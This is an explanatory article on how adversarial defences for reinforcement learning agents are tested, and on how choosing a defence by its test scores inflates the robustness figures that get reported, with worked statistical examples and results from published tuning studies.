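# Keeping test episodes out of the choice of defence for robust reinforcement learning agents

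## What is a defence for a reinforcement learning agent, and how is one chosen?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in an environment, such as a video game, a driving simulator or a simulated robot. At each step the program receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Small, well-aimed changes to the observations can make even a well-trained program act badly, and researchers have proposed many defences against them. People usually choose a defence by running defended programs under attack and comparing their scores. But a score that was used to choose a defence is no longer a fair measure of how well that defence works.

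### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is the program that acts. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. In current work the policy is a neural network. An episode is one run of the agent in its environment, from a starting state until, for example, a walking robot falls over or time runs out. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Theoretical papers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but this doesn't affect anything below. A defence is a training method, or a processing step at run time, meant to keep the return high under attack.

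### The attack on observations

The standard attack corrupts only the agent's observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this attack formally and illustrates it with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and may crash into a wall. The attacker replaces the true state, s, with s̃ in what the agent observes. The agent acts on s̃, but the environment continues from s. The attack budget, ε, is the most that any coordinate of the observation may change. In the paper's Atari experiments, ε was 1/255 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is one brightness level. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it was 0.075 on normalised sensor readings.

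An attacker is then a function h that maps each state to a permitted substitute, and H<sub>ε</sub> is the set of all such functions. The robust return of a policy is its expected return under the worst of them:

$$R_\varepsilon(\pi) = \min_{h \in H_\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \;\Big|\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h(s_t))\Big]$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> and a<sub>t</sub> are the reward and the action at step t. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeating a certain update over all states converges to the discounted form of this minimum. The update requires the environment's transition probabilities, so it suits a toy grid far better than a robot with continuous sensors. In practice, an evaluator runs a finite set of attackers, called the attack suite, and reports the lowest average return among them. Apart from sampling error, this figure is never below the true minimum,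 because the suite includes only some of the possible attackers.

Testing an agent only against weak attacks can greatly overstate its robustness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on an undefended agent that controls Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The agent's return averaged 5,687 without attack and 5,261 under random noise within the budget, so it would have seemed robust in a test that used only noise. The strongest attack from the 2020 paper reduced the average to 268, and the 2021 paper's new attack reduced it to −872, with the robot moving away from its goal.

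### Five attackers

The cheapest attackers follow a gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how a loss for the policy changes with each coordinate of the observation o, and moves every coordinate by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o \mathcal{L}(\pi, o)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the same kind and moves the result back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing agents under attack, uses ten steps of size ε/10 by default.

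FGSM and PGD perturb each observation separately. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls such attacks myopic because they only try to stop the agent from taking the best action at the current step, whereas the strongest attacker may allow a step that looks harmless if it leads the agent into a bad situation later. An attacker that plans ahead must first learn something about what happens in later steps.

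The Robust SARSA attack, from the 2020 paper, learns to predict the return that follows each action of the fixed policy. A penalty keeps the prediction from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because the gradient of such a prediction would be useless for the attack. The attacker then adjusts the observation by gradient steps so that the agent picks an action with a low predicted return.

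SA-RL, the attack that drove Ant to −872, treats the agent and environment together as one new environment, in which a second reinforcement learner outputs the perturbation and receives the negative of the agent's reward. In principle the best such learner is the strongest attacker, and it needs no access to the agent's network. With images, though, the learner must output a perturbation for every pixel, and Sun and colleagues found that training becomes intractable. Their own attacker, PA-AD, has two parts. A learned "director" proposes a direction in which to push the agent's choice of action, and an "actor", which needs no learning, computes the change in the observation that pushes it that way. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director's problem is far smaller, but the actor needs access to the agent's network.

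Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD are learned attackers whose strength depends on their own settings, such as learning rates. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers against each agent and reported the agent's lowest return.

### The defences

One family of defences adds a penalty to the training loss. SA-Reg, the method of the 2020 paper, penalises the policy for changing its mind under perturbation:

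$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} + \kappa \cdot \max_{\tilde{s}} \; D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, D measures how far apart two action distributions are, the maximum is over all permitted s̃, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is based on a theorem that the value an agent loses to the strongest attacker is at most a constant times the largest change in its action distribution that a permitted s̃ can cause. The versions for particular training algorithms are called SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

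*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes RADIAL as a method that modifies the loss directly. Software computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output over all permitted perturbations. RADIAL then trains the agent on the loss for the worst case within those bounds, in which good actions are as improbable as possible and bad ones as probable as possible. Both methods treat each step separately and do not quantify the damage that builds up over an episode.

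A second family trains the agent against a learned attacker. SA-ATLA alternates between training an SA-RL attacker against a fixed agent and training the agent against a fixed attacker. PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD attacker. The second learner adds training time. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues found that PA-ATLA took nearly four times as long to train as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the undefended algorithm on which they built every method.

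WocaR-RL makes the agent robust without training an attacker. It trains an extra network to estimate the return that would follow each action if the worst possible attacker chose every later observation, and teaches the agent to prefer actions with high estimates. It also applies the SA-Reg penalty, with more weight on states where a bad action would lower the return most.

Run-time filters leave the trained agent unchanged and clean each observation before the policy receives it. RoAd-RL includes a moving average over the last three observations, a running median over five, rounding to four bits, added random noise, a clip for outliers, and a detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last clean one. Filters take little computation, but they can make an agent perform worse. Mohan and colleagues score an agent by the area under its return curve as ε grows, divided by the same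 quantity without attack or filter, so 1.0 means no loss. In the game LunarLander, an agent trained with the algorithm SAC scored 0.590 under PGD. The moving average raised its score to 0.752, while the outlier clip lowered it to −0.846. In a highway driving simulator, PGD did not harm a SAC agent (1.004), but the same moving average cut its score to 0.530. These highway results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that temporal smoothing performs consistently well.

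### What the developer chooses

Between a list of published defences and one agent ready for use lie several decisions:

- The method. No defence wins everywhere. In the tests by Andam and colleagues, the lowest return under any attacker on HalfCheetah was 3,796 for SA-Reg and 1,934 for PA-ATLA. On the two-legged Walker2d the order reversed, with 401 for SA-Reg and 1,624 for PA-ATLA.
- The penalty strength κ, along with learning rates and similar settings. Zhang and colleagues chose κ for SA-PPO from six values between 0.003 and 1.0. Too much is as bad as too little: at κ = 1.0 the Hopper agent in the 2021 paper earned only 1,436 without any attack, against 3,705 for the SA-PPO agent in the main results.
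- The checkpoint, meaning the saved copy of the agent at some point in training. One defended Hopper agent of the 2021 paper scored 3,181 under Robust SARSA at 80% of training and 2,244 at the end. Fifty episodes per figure give a standard error of roughly 90, so luck in the episodes does not explain the gap, though an attacker that happened to train better against the later copy might explain part of it.
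- The training run. A training run is one complete training from one random seed, and two runs with identical settings can produce very different agents.
- The settings of a filter, such as its window length or the threshold beyond which it treats a reading as an outlier. RoAd-RL's outlier clip uses four median absolute deviations by default; nothing in theory singles out that number.

A candidate is one defence with all its settings fixed, so six values of κ make six candidates. With 21 training runs per candidate and five checkpoints per run, the developer has 630 saved agents to compare.

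### Training, validation and test episodes

A developer can use episodes in three ways. Training episodes are for updating the network's weights. Validation episodes are for choosing among candidates, checkpoints or runs. Test episodes are only for computing the reported score, and the developer runs them only after every choice is final.

In image classification, this division often comes with the data, because the publisher of a dataset publicly designates some images as the test set. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset to divide. The agent generates its own data by acting, and the data it gets depends on what it has already learned. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) remark in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that, for this reason, train and test splits, overfitting and model selection are "either different or non-existent" in reinforcement learning.

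A simulator can produce as many new test episodes as the developer has computing power to run, but nothing marks an episode as reserved for testing. The developer calls the same function to tune a defence and to score it, and the two sets of episodes differ only if the random seeds do. RoAd-RL computes the seed of each episode from the experiment's seed s and the episode's number ℓ, as (s × 10007 + ℓ) mod 2<sup>31</sup>. This helps reproducibility, but a developer who tunes a filter with experiment seeds 0, 1 and 2 and later reports results with the same seeds has tested on the validation episodes. Using different seeds is only part of the remedy, since the attackers and the training runs may need to be held out as well.

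### A claim about an agent and a claim about a method

The claim a score is meant to support determines what must be held back for the test. Patterson and colleagues distinguish the agent, a single individual, from the algorithm, which produces many agents, and compare the two to one laboratory rat and its subspecies. Agents from the same algorithm differ because their networks start from different random weights and because each then meets a different stream of experience. A company about to install one controller therefore needs evidence that this trained agent is robust, while a researcher publishing a method for others to train with needs evidence that the method yields robust agents.

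Suppose a developer trains five agents with the same method and settings, attacks each on validation episodes, and finds returns of 900, 1,100, 1,200, 1,400 and 2,400. She keeps the agent with the 2,400 return and attacks it again on fresh test episodes, where it averages 2,250. She may report 2,250 as that agent's average return against that attack suite, even though she chose the best of five, because the test episodes played no part in the choice and she will use the same agent she tested.

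The score of 2,250 is a badly misleading description of the method. Someone who trains one new agent the same way should expect about 1,200, the median of the five runs, or 1,400, their mean. Re-testing on fresh episodes does not correct this, because the luck was in the training run and the re-test used the same trained agent. A rival method whose typical run reaches 1,500 would look worse in a table beside 2,250, although it is better for anyone who trains once. Picking the best of more runs would increase the distortion, since the best of fifty tends to score higher than the best of five.

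She could reasonably define her method to include the selection, training five agents and keeping the one that does best on validation episodes. One trial of that method then consists of five training runs and a choice, so she has carried out only one trial. To estimate how well the method usually does, she would have to repeat the whole procedure several times with new seeds. For a fair comparison, she would also have to allow the rival method five runs and a choice.

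Published work on robust agents has often aimed to show how well a method typically performs. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setup and reported the one with median robustness instead of the best. The 2020 paper on SA-DDPG likewise reported the median agent from 11 training runs.

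## Why does choosing on test episodes inflate reported robustness?

Reporting the median of several training runs prevents one lucky run from representing a whole method. But the developer still has to choose among methods and settings, and the candidate that scores highest has usually had some luck. If she publishes the score she used to choose it, the published figure includes that luck. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, economists call it the winner's curse, and Patterson and colleagues call it maximisation bias.

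### Why the highest score is too high

Take the simplest case, in which the developer has one attacker and it really is the strongest that the budget allows. Each of K candidates plays some episodes against it, and a candidate's score X<sub>k</sub> is its average return. The score is the candidate's robust return μ<sub>k</sub> plus an error e<sub>k</sub> from chance events in the episodes:

$$X_k = \mu_k + e_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_k] = 0$$

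Each score is fair on its own, because the errors average out to zero. The trouble starts when the developer picks the highest. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate with the highest robust return. However the episodes turn out, X<sub>w</sub> is at least X<sub>b</sub>, because w won. The same order must then hold on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[X_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_w]$$

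The selection inflation, E[X<sub>w</sub>] − E[μ<sub>w</sub>], is the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds the winner's robust return, and it can't be negative. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) contains much the same short proof, because taking the highest of several estimated action values causes the same inflation inside a learning agent. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proved that E[X<sub>w</sub>] equals μ<sub>b</sub> only if every candidate tied for best is certain to get the top score, a condition that noisy scores almost never meet.

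Choosing on test episodes inflates reported robustness even when researchers are careful and honest, because a defence is more likely to be chosen if its test score overestimates its robustness. The scores of chosen defences are therefore too high on average, even though the scores of all candidates together are not.

### Ten defences with the same robust return

The inflation has a simple formula when all K candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. Let σ be the standard error of each score, and let m<sub>K</sub> be the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Then

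$$\text{selection inflation} = \sigma \, m_K$$

Suppose ten defences all have a true robust return of 1,000, and the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 600. That is within the range Andam and colleagues report for the attacker that hurt each agent most, where standard deviations run from 52, for two agents on Hopper, to 2,097, for one on Walker2d. If the developer plays 40 episodes per defence, the standard error of each score is 600/√40, or about 95. For ten candidates m<sub>K</sub> is about 1.54, so the winner's score is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 146, too high. She would report a robust return of about 1,146 for a defence that is no better than the nine she rejected.

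| Equally good candidates | m<sub>K</sub> | Inflation, 40 episodes each | Inflation, 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 54 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 146 | 29 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 194 | 39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 238 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 308 | 62 |

The inflation rises slowly with the number of candidate defences, roughly doubling as that number goes from ten to a thousand. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test episodes, so 25 times as many episodes reduce it to a fifth.

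Returns under attack are often far from normally distributed, since a walking robot tends either to fall early or to finish the episode. Averages over 40 episodes are closer to normal, and Van Hasselt cites an upper bound on the expected inflation that holds for any distribution. For K candidates whose averages each have standard error σ, the bound is σ√(K − 1). For the ten defences with 40 episodes each, this is 285, about twice the inflation expected if the errors are normal.

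### Luck in the training runs

So far each defence has been a single trained agent. When the developer compares training methods instead, each method's score also depends on luck in its training runs. Suppose the ten methods are equally good, the robust returns of agents trained by the same method have a standard deviation of 300, and the developer trains three agents per method. Even if she knew every agent's robust return exactly, each method's three-agent average would have a standard error of 300/√3, or about 173. The highest of the ten averages would be expected to overstate its method's robust return by about 267.

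Running more episodes barely reduces the inflation. The total is about 280 with 40 episodes for each of the three agents and 267 with 1,000, and adding more episodes doesn't lower it further. Only more training runs lower it substantially, and averaging over 21 runs, the number Zhang and colleagues trained for each setup, would leave about 101. Since a training run takes far more computing time than an episode, a developer will be tempted to run more episodes instead. She then measures three agents very precisely, but the small error bars in her table don't account for any of the 267.

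### When the candidates differ

The inflation shrinks when one defence is clearly best, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives simulated figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors. The excess falls to 0.54 when the values are one standard error apart, 0.21 when they are two apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. As the spacing grows from zero to three standard errors, the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 98%.

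In the 40-episode example, one standard error is 95 points of return, so three defences would have to be almost 300 points apart before the developer could ignore the inflation. Settings of the same defence, such as neighbouring values of the penalty strength κ, will often be much closer together.

The developer can't correct the winner's score by simply subtracting the expected inflation, because the right amount depends on how far apart the candidates truly are, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Subtracting 146 would be correct if all ten defences were equally good, but far too much if one were much better than the rest. Van Hasselt notes that, even for two normal distributions, no estimator of the highest mean is unbiased in every case. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections on simulated marketing experiments and found that none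 was best throughout. Leaving the winner's score unchanged worked best when the options differed a lot, and splitting the data between choosing and estimating worked best when they were similar.

### Errors that the candidates share

The formula also assumed independent errors. Developers often run every candidate with the same episode seeds, so that all of them face the same starting states. An unusually easy set of starting states then raises all ten scores together and gives no candidate an advantage. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the shared part drops out of the competition and the inflation becomes

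$$\sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_K$$

With ρ = 0.75, the inflation for the ten defences falls by half, from 146 to 73. Sharing seeds also improves the choice of defence, since Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing by seed because the difference between two algorithms is easier to detect when both have faced the same difficult starts.

However, ρ may be small, because two agents that start in the same state diverge as soon as they act differently, and after a few hundred steps their episodes may have little in common. Shared episode seeds also don't reduce the effect of luck in the training runs. The shared error also remains in the published score. It doesn't raise the score on average, but an easy set of starting states will make the winner's score too high.

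Some evidence on correlated errors comes from ordinary classification. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) had a program pick the algorithm with the best test score on about 2,000 datasets, and the inflation was the same whether the pool held 1, 5 or 11 algorithms. Roth's explanation is that algorithms tested on the same data make highly correlated errors, so a larger pool adds almost no new chances of a lucky score. That would explain why the inflation did not grow with the pool, but not why it appeared with a pool of one, where there was nothing to choose. Some of the inflation therefore probably has a different cause.

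### When one method gets more tuning than its rival

Inflation also distorts comparisons between methods, because it grows with the number of candidates tried for each one. Suppose a developer tries 50 settings of her own defence and 5 of a rival defence, with 40 test episodes for each setting, and every setting has a true robust return of 1,000. Her best setting will score about 1,213 and the rival's about 1,110, so her defence will appear better by about 103 when the two are equally robust. If she runs the rival only at its default settings, the apparent advantage rises to about 213.

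Patterson and colleagues show the extreme case with 100 or 1,000 identical configurations. The reported maximum keeps rising as the researcher adds copies, although the algorithm never changes. They point out that heavy tuning can also inflate a baseline's score, which may lead a researcher to drop a useful idea. As a minimum, they ask researchers to try the same number of configurations for every algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter tried at six values, a rival with two hyperparameters might get three values of one and two of the other, which also gives six configurations.

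Tuning can inflate some defences' scores more than others' even when each defence has the same number of settings and episodes, because the inflation is proportional to the standard error, and some defences are much noisier than others. Under the Robust SARSA attack on HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues report a standard deviation of 92 for SA-Reg and 1,423 for PA-ATLA. With equal numbers of settings and episodes, tuning would inflate PA-ATLA's score about fifteen times as much as SA-Reg's, if the settings within each defence were about equally good and equally noisy.

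### An overstated score and a wrong choice

Choosing on noisy scores can do two kinds of harm. The developer may believe the chosen defence to be better than it is, and she may choose the wrong defence. Berman and colleagues connect the two with an identity, which in the notation used here is

$$X_w - \mu_w \;=\; (X_w - \mu_b) \;+\; (\mu_b - \mu_w)$$

The left side is the error in the winner's score. The last term, called regret, is the return the developer gives up by not picking the best candidate. The remaining term is the difference between the winner's score and the best return any candidate could have provided.

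These quantities are easy to confuse. At a spacing of one standard error, Smith and Winkler's original paper gave the excess as 0.22, and the correction changed this to 0.54. They mention an error in their simulation but don't describe it. However, 0.22 is very nearly the result of comparing the winner's estimate with the best option's true value instead of the winner's own true value. The difference of 0.32 standard errors is then the regret. With a standard error of 95, the score is about 51 points too high, and wrong choices reduce the return by about 30 points on average.

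If that reading of the withdrawn figures is right, they also show how the regret changes. It is zero when the three options are equal, since no choice can be wrong. It peaks at about a third of a standard error, when the options are 0.8 standard errors apart, and falls as the best one becomes obvious. Noise in the episodes therefore lowers the developer's real return by less than it raises her published score, at least with three equally noisy options.

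Whether an overstated score matters depends on what the developer wants. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) distinguish "meta-overfitting", a gap between a configuration's validation error and its true error, from "overtuning", where the search ends with a configuration that is truly worse than one that led earlier. Overtuning requires some meta-overfitting, but meta-overfitting can occur without overtuning, because an error that raises all scores equally doesn't change their order. They regard the gap itself as unimportant for tuning, since the scores serve only to rank configurations. That is reasonable for someone who just wants a good setting, but it doesn't help a reader who has to decide from the published score whether an agent is robust enough to use.

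Wrong choices become common when some candidates' scores are noisier than others'. Suppose nine defences each have a robust return of 1,000 and an episode standard deviation of 600, while a tenth has a robust return of 1,050 and a standard deviation of 100. After 40 episodes each, the highest score among the nine will be about 1,141 on average. The tenth defence will be chosen only about one time in twenty, even though it is the best.

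*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay based on Smith and Winkler's work, recommends a Bayesian remedy: combine each score with a prior expectation, and give noisy scores less weight. Let m be the average robust return one would expect of such defences and τ the standard deviation of their true differences. The adjusted score is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(X_k - m)$$

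With m = 1,000 and τ = 50, the noisy winner's 1,141 shrinks to 1,031, while a score of 1,050 for the steady defence shrinks only to 1,045, so the steady defence now has the higher score. But a reader who commented on the essay objected that it isn't obvious which prior (here, which m and τ) to use, and someone testing a new kind of defence will have little to base the choice on.

Re-testing the winner on fresh episodes removes the overstatement without needing a prior, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice. Van Hasselt showed that the fresh estimate is on average below the best candidate's true value whenever an inferior candidate has some chance of winning. Patterson and colleagues add that a long re-test gives a narrow confidence interval for the chosen setting, which readers may mistake for certainty about the best setting.

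### Weaknesses that the attack suite misses

All of the errors above shrink with enough episodes or enough training runs. Robustness scores have another error, which doesn't: the suite may lack the strongest permitted attacker. For a real suite the score is therefore

$$X_k = \mu_k + g_k + e_k, \qquad g_k \ge 0$$

where g<sub>k</sub> is the gap between the lowest true return within the suite and the lowest return that any permitted attacker could cause. Further episodes against the same attackers reduce e<sub>k</sub> and leave g<sub>k</sub> exactly as it was. A developer who picks the highest score favours candidates with a large g<sub>k</sub>, just as she favours those with a lucky e<sub>k</sub>.

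Suppose that each of the ten defences can be broken by some permitted attacker, which cuts the return from 3,000 to 500. The suite is good and finds the break in any given defence with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten breaks is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. The other 89% of the time, at least one defence looks unbroken, and the developer selects one of these because it scores 3,000 while the defences with known breaks score 500.

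If this suite tested a single defence, without selection, it would miss the weakness 20% of the time, and the average score would be 1,000 against a true 500. If the highest-scoring of ten defences is chosen, its average score on the suite is about 2,730. Playing a million episodes would not lower that score, because the agent does earn 3,000 against every attacker in the suite. An independent suite of equal power would miss the chosen defence's weakness only 20% of the time.

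A better suite helps less if the developer also tries more candidates. A suite that finds 95% of breaks will fail to break at least one of ten breakable defences in 40% of cases, and at least one of fifty in 92%.

The same mechanism also leads to wrong choices. If one of the ten defences is truly unbreakable and the other nine are breakable as before, the unbreakable one will survive the suite, and so will an average of 1.8 of the others. If all the survivors score about 3,000 and small errors decide among them, the developer picks the unbreakable defence about 45% of the time.

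The 89% figure holds only if the misses are independent. If the ten defences were so alike that the suite broke either all of them or none, selection would add nothing and the figure would be 20%. Real cases lie in between, and an experiment by Andam and colleagues suggests that they can be far from the 20% end. They trained PA-AD attackers with 432 different settings against six defences and listed the strongest 5% of settings (about 22) for each defence. These lists had little overlap. A setting that breaks one defence may therefore be useless against another, so a small suite can easily break nine defences and miss the weakness of the tenth.

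Attackers tuned against older defences are probably weaker against a new one that works differently. If the suite finds 95% of breaks in familiar defences and 50% in an unfamiliar one, each familiar defence looks unbroken 5% of the time and the unfamiliar one half the time. The developer would tend to select the unfamiliar one because nobody has yet learned how to attack it.

A second suite is rarely independent of the first. If both contain gradient attacks and the chosen defence makes gradients useless, both will fail to detect the same weakness, and the defence will pass the second suite much more often than 20% of the time.

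### The lowest of many attacker scores

Another bias makes agents look less robust than they are. Each attacker's average contains some error from the episodes, and the evaluator reports the lowest average, which is likely to have a negative error. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the general case, in which a program picks the decision with the lowest average loss in its data. In expectation, that average is lower than the decision's true loss.

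If an agent's true return is 1,000 against each of 100 equally strong attackers, and each attacker plays 40 episodes with the usual standard deviation of 600, the lowest average will be about 762. Zhang and colleagues used suites of about this size or larger. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, but ran 1,000 episodes for each. With equally strong attackers and the same standard deviation, their lowest average would be only about 66 too low. For the Walker2d agent, whose standard deviation is 2,097, it would be roughly 230 too low, a large error for an agent with a reported return of 401. Real attackers differ in strength, so the actual errors are probably smaller.

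Luck in the episodes is different from luck in training the attacker. A learned attacker that happens to train unusually well is stronger, and it would also lower the agent's return in new episodes. Since the robust return is the agent's return against the strongest permitted attacker, finding this attacker by luck makes the estimate more accurate.

Averaging over attackers would avoid the bias, but it would also hide the severe failures the test is meant to find. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers. One agent ranked first on both mean and median score, even though some attackers reduced its score to almost nothing and a lower-ranked agent had no such failures.

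So a published score is often found by taking each defence's lowest score against any attacker, then reporting the highest of these. Taking the lowest biases the result downward, and choosing the highest biases it upward. Suppose again that ten defences each have a true return of 1,000, now against every attacker in the suite, with 40 episodes for each pairing and independent errors. With one attacker, the winner's score averages 1,146. With four, the two biases cancel almost exactly and the average is 1,000. With twenty, it is about 892.

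With four attackers, the developer's published figure would be accurate only by accident. If she tried fifty defences instead of ten, the average figure would rise to about 1,041, even though the defences were no better. With twenty attackers, her figure looks cautious, but she is still choosing among the defences on the basis of noise. The downward bias also doesn't protect against missed weaknesses. A suite of twenty attackers may understate an agent's return by 100 points because of noise in the episodes, and overstate it by 2,500 because the suite lacks the one attacker that breaks the agent.

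## How large has the inflation been where it was measured?

The inflation calculated for ten imaginary defences depended on assumed standard deviations. Researchers have measured real gaps between tuning scores and test scores for ordinary reinforcement learning agents and for classifiers, but nobody appears to have published such a measurement for reinforcement learning agents under attack. The measured gaps range from almost nothing to a 90% drop in score on new training runs.

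### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, searched for good settings on one group of random seeds, then trained new agents with the chosen settings on seeds the search had not used. Because a seed here determines a whole training run, the difference between the two scores mainly reflects luck in training.

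One task was Acrobot, where an agent trained with PPO swings a two-link arm up to a target height and loses a point for every step it takes, usually up to 500. The other was Pendulum, where an agent trained with SAC balances a pole. The table gives points lost, so lower is better. The tuning score is before the arrow and the test score is after it.

| Task | Tuning seeds | Random search | DEHB | PB2 |
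|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 78 → 137 | 71 → 341 | 305 → 354 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 88 → 99 | 76 → 381 | 301 → 411 |
| Acrobot | 5 | 89 → 117 | 79 → 465 | 229 → 472 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 108 → 100 | 156 → 465 | 405 → 474 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 89 → 168 | 112 → 151 | 78 → 841 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 151 → 159 | 125 → 145 | 133 → 171 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 135 → 398 | 127 → 350 | 134 → 661 |
| Pendulum | 10 | 145 → 150 | 742 → 319 | 282 → 469 |

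Random search draws settings at random, trains an agent with each and keeps the best. The budget was ten full training runs, so with one seed random search chose among ten candidates. DEHB trains agents briefly with many settings, then trains longer with only the promising ones. PB2 trains eight agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, and changes their settings during training.

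Random search comes closest to the simple case of picking the highest of K scores. With one tuning seed, its gap was 59 points on Acrobot and 80 on Pendulum. With three seeds, the gaps fell to 11 and 8. A drop is expected because each candidate's score averages over more training runs. With five seeds, the Pendulum gap was 263, which doesn't fit this pattern, but the test scores had a standard deviation of 486 across repetitions of the search, so a few failed repetitions could have produced it.

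The one-seed figures also need some caution, because the tuning scores of 78 and 89 match the ones Eimer and colleagues report elsewhere for a search over the learning rate alone. The same comparison gives 83 and 144 for the full search. If 83 and 144 are the right starting points, the gaps are about 54 and 24.

### Gaps too large for luck

DEHB's results on Acrobot are the most striking in the table, and luck in the training runs can't explain them. With five tuning seeds, the chosen settings lost an average of 79 points in tuning and 465 in testing. If each training run either learns the task and loses about 79 points or fails and loses all 500, a test average of 465 means that about one run in twelve succeeds. The chance that all five tuning runs succeed is then about four in a million, so a search would have to try a very large number of settings to find one that did this by luck. Yet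 the tuning scores had a standard deviation of only 1.2 across repetitions, so DEHB found such a setting nearly every time.

The gap grew from 271 points with one tuning seed to 386 with five, although more seeds should also have narrowed it. Eimer and colleagues attribute the gaps to overfitting to the tuning seeds, and suggest that using several seeds makes the search harder. Something else probably differed between tuning and testing, and it may have been the length of training, because DEHB also scores agents that have completed only a fraction of their training.

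Part of PB2's gap may come from comparing two different procedures. An agent that wins PB2's search has inherited network weights from the best agents at several points in training, but an agent retrained with the same schedule of settings inherits none.

### Larger searches

Eimer and colleagues also ran harder tests on three robots from the Brax simulator and three video games from the Procgen collection. They tuned on five seeds, tested on ten new ones, and repeated each search three times. Higher scores are better in these tests.

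With a budget of 16 training runs, the tuning score was higher than the test score in 9 of 18 comparisons, as expected by chance. With 64 runs, it was higher in 17 of 21. The comparisons overlap and there were only three repetitions, but the counts are consistent with the expectation that inflation grows with the number of candidates.

Test scores can also be much higher than tuning scores. With the small budget, random search on Ant scored 2,515 in tuning and 5,165 in testing. Picking the highest tuning score cannot lower that score on average, so a gap this large in the opposite direction shows how unreliable three repetitions are.

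Random search with the larger budget produced the most damaging results:

| Robot | Published settings, test seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,448 | 6,344 | 669 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,904 | 7,891 | 950 |
| Humanoid | 3,235 | 2,932 | 325 |

The new settings are far worse than the published ones on Ant and HalfCheetah, but a researcher who reported the tuning scores would claim an improvement on both. As with DEHB, the drops look too large to be luck alone. If a HalfCheetah run scores either about 7,891 or nothing, the chance that any of 64 such settings succeeds on all five tuning seeds is well under 1%. The table is therefore good evidence that tuning scores can mislead badly, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the error comes from choosing the highest score.

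### How often the wrong algorithm wins

An overstated score does the most harm when it changes which method looks best. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often that happens. The researchers ran four learning algorithms on six small tasks, with 48 or 72 settings per algorithm and 250 training runs for each setting on each task. They treated the averages over all 250 runs as true performance. Then they drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers, each tuning every algorithm separately on each task and ranking the four. The table gives the share of simulated papers with a wrong ranking.

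| Runs per setting | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These simulated papers seem to have ranked the algorithms on the same runs they used to choose the settings. Patterson and colleagues put the computing time of the ten-run version at about 2,208 hours, which is exactly enough for ten runs of every setting and leaves no time for a re-test. The error rates therefore combine the effects of overstated scores, wrongly chosen settings, and the difficulty of ranking four algorithms on a few runs, and the study doesn't separate them.

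One of its examples shows why three runs per setting can be misleading. On Cartpole, with default settings, about 70% of training runs of the DQN algorithm ended near a return of 20 and 30% near 250, for a mean of about 89. If all 48 settings behaved this way and each were run three times, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one got three good runs, leading the developer to report a return of about 250 for a setting that averages 89.

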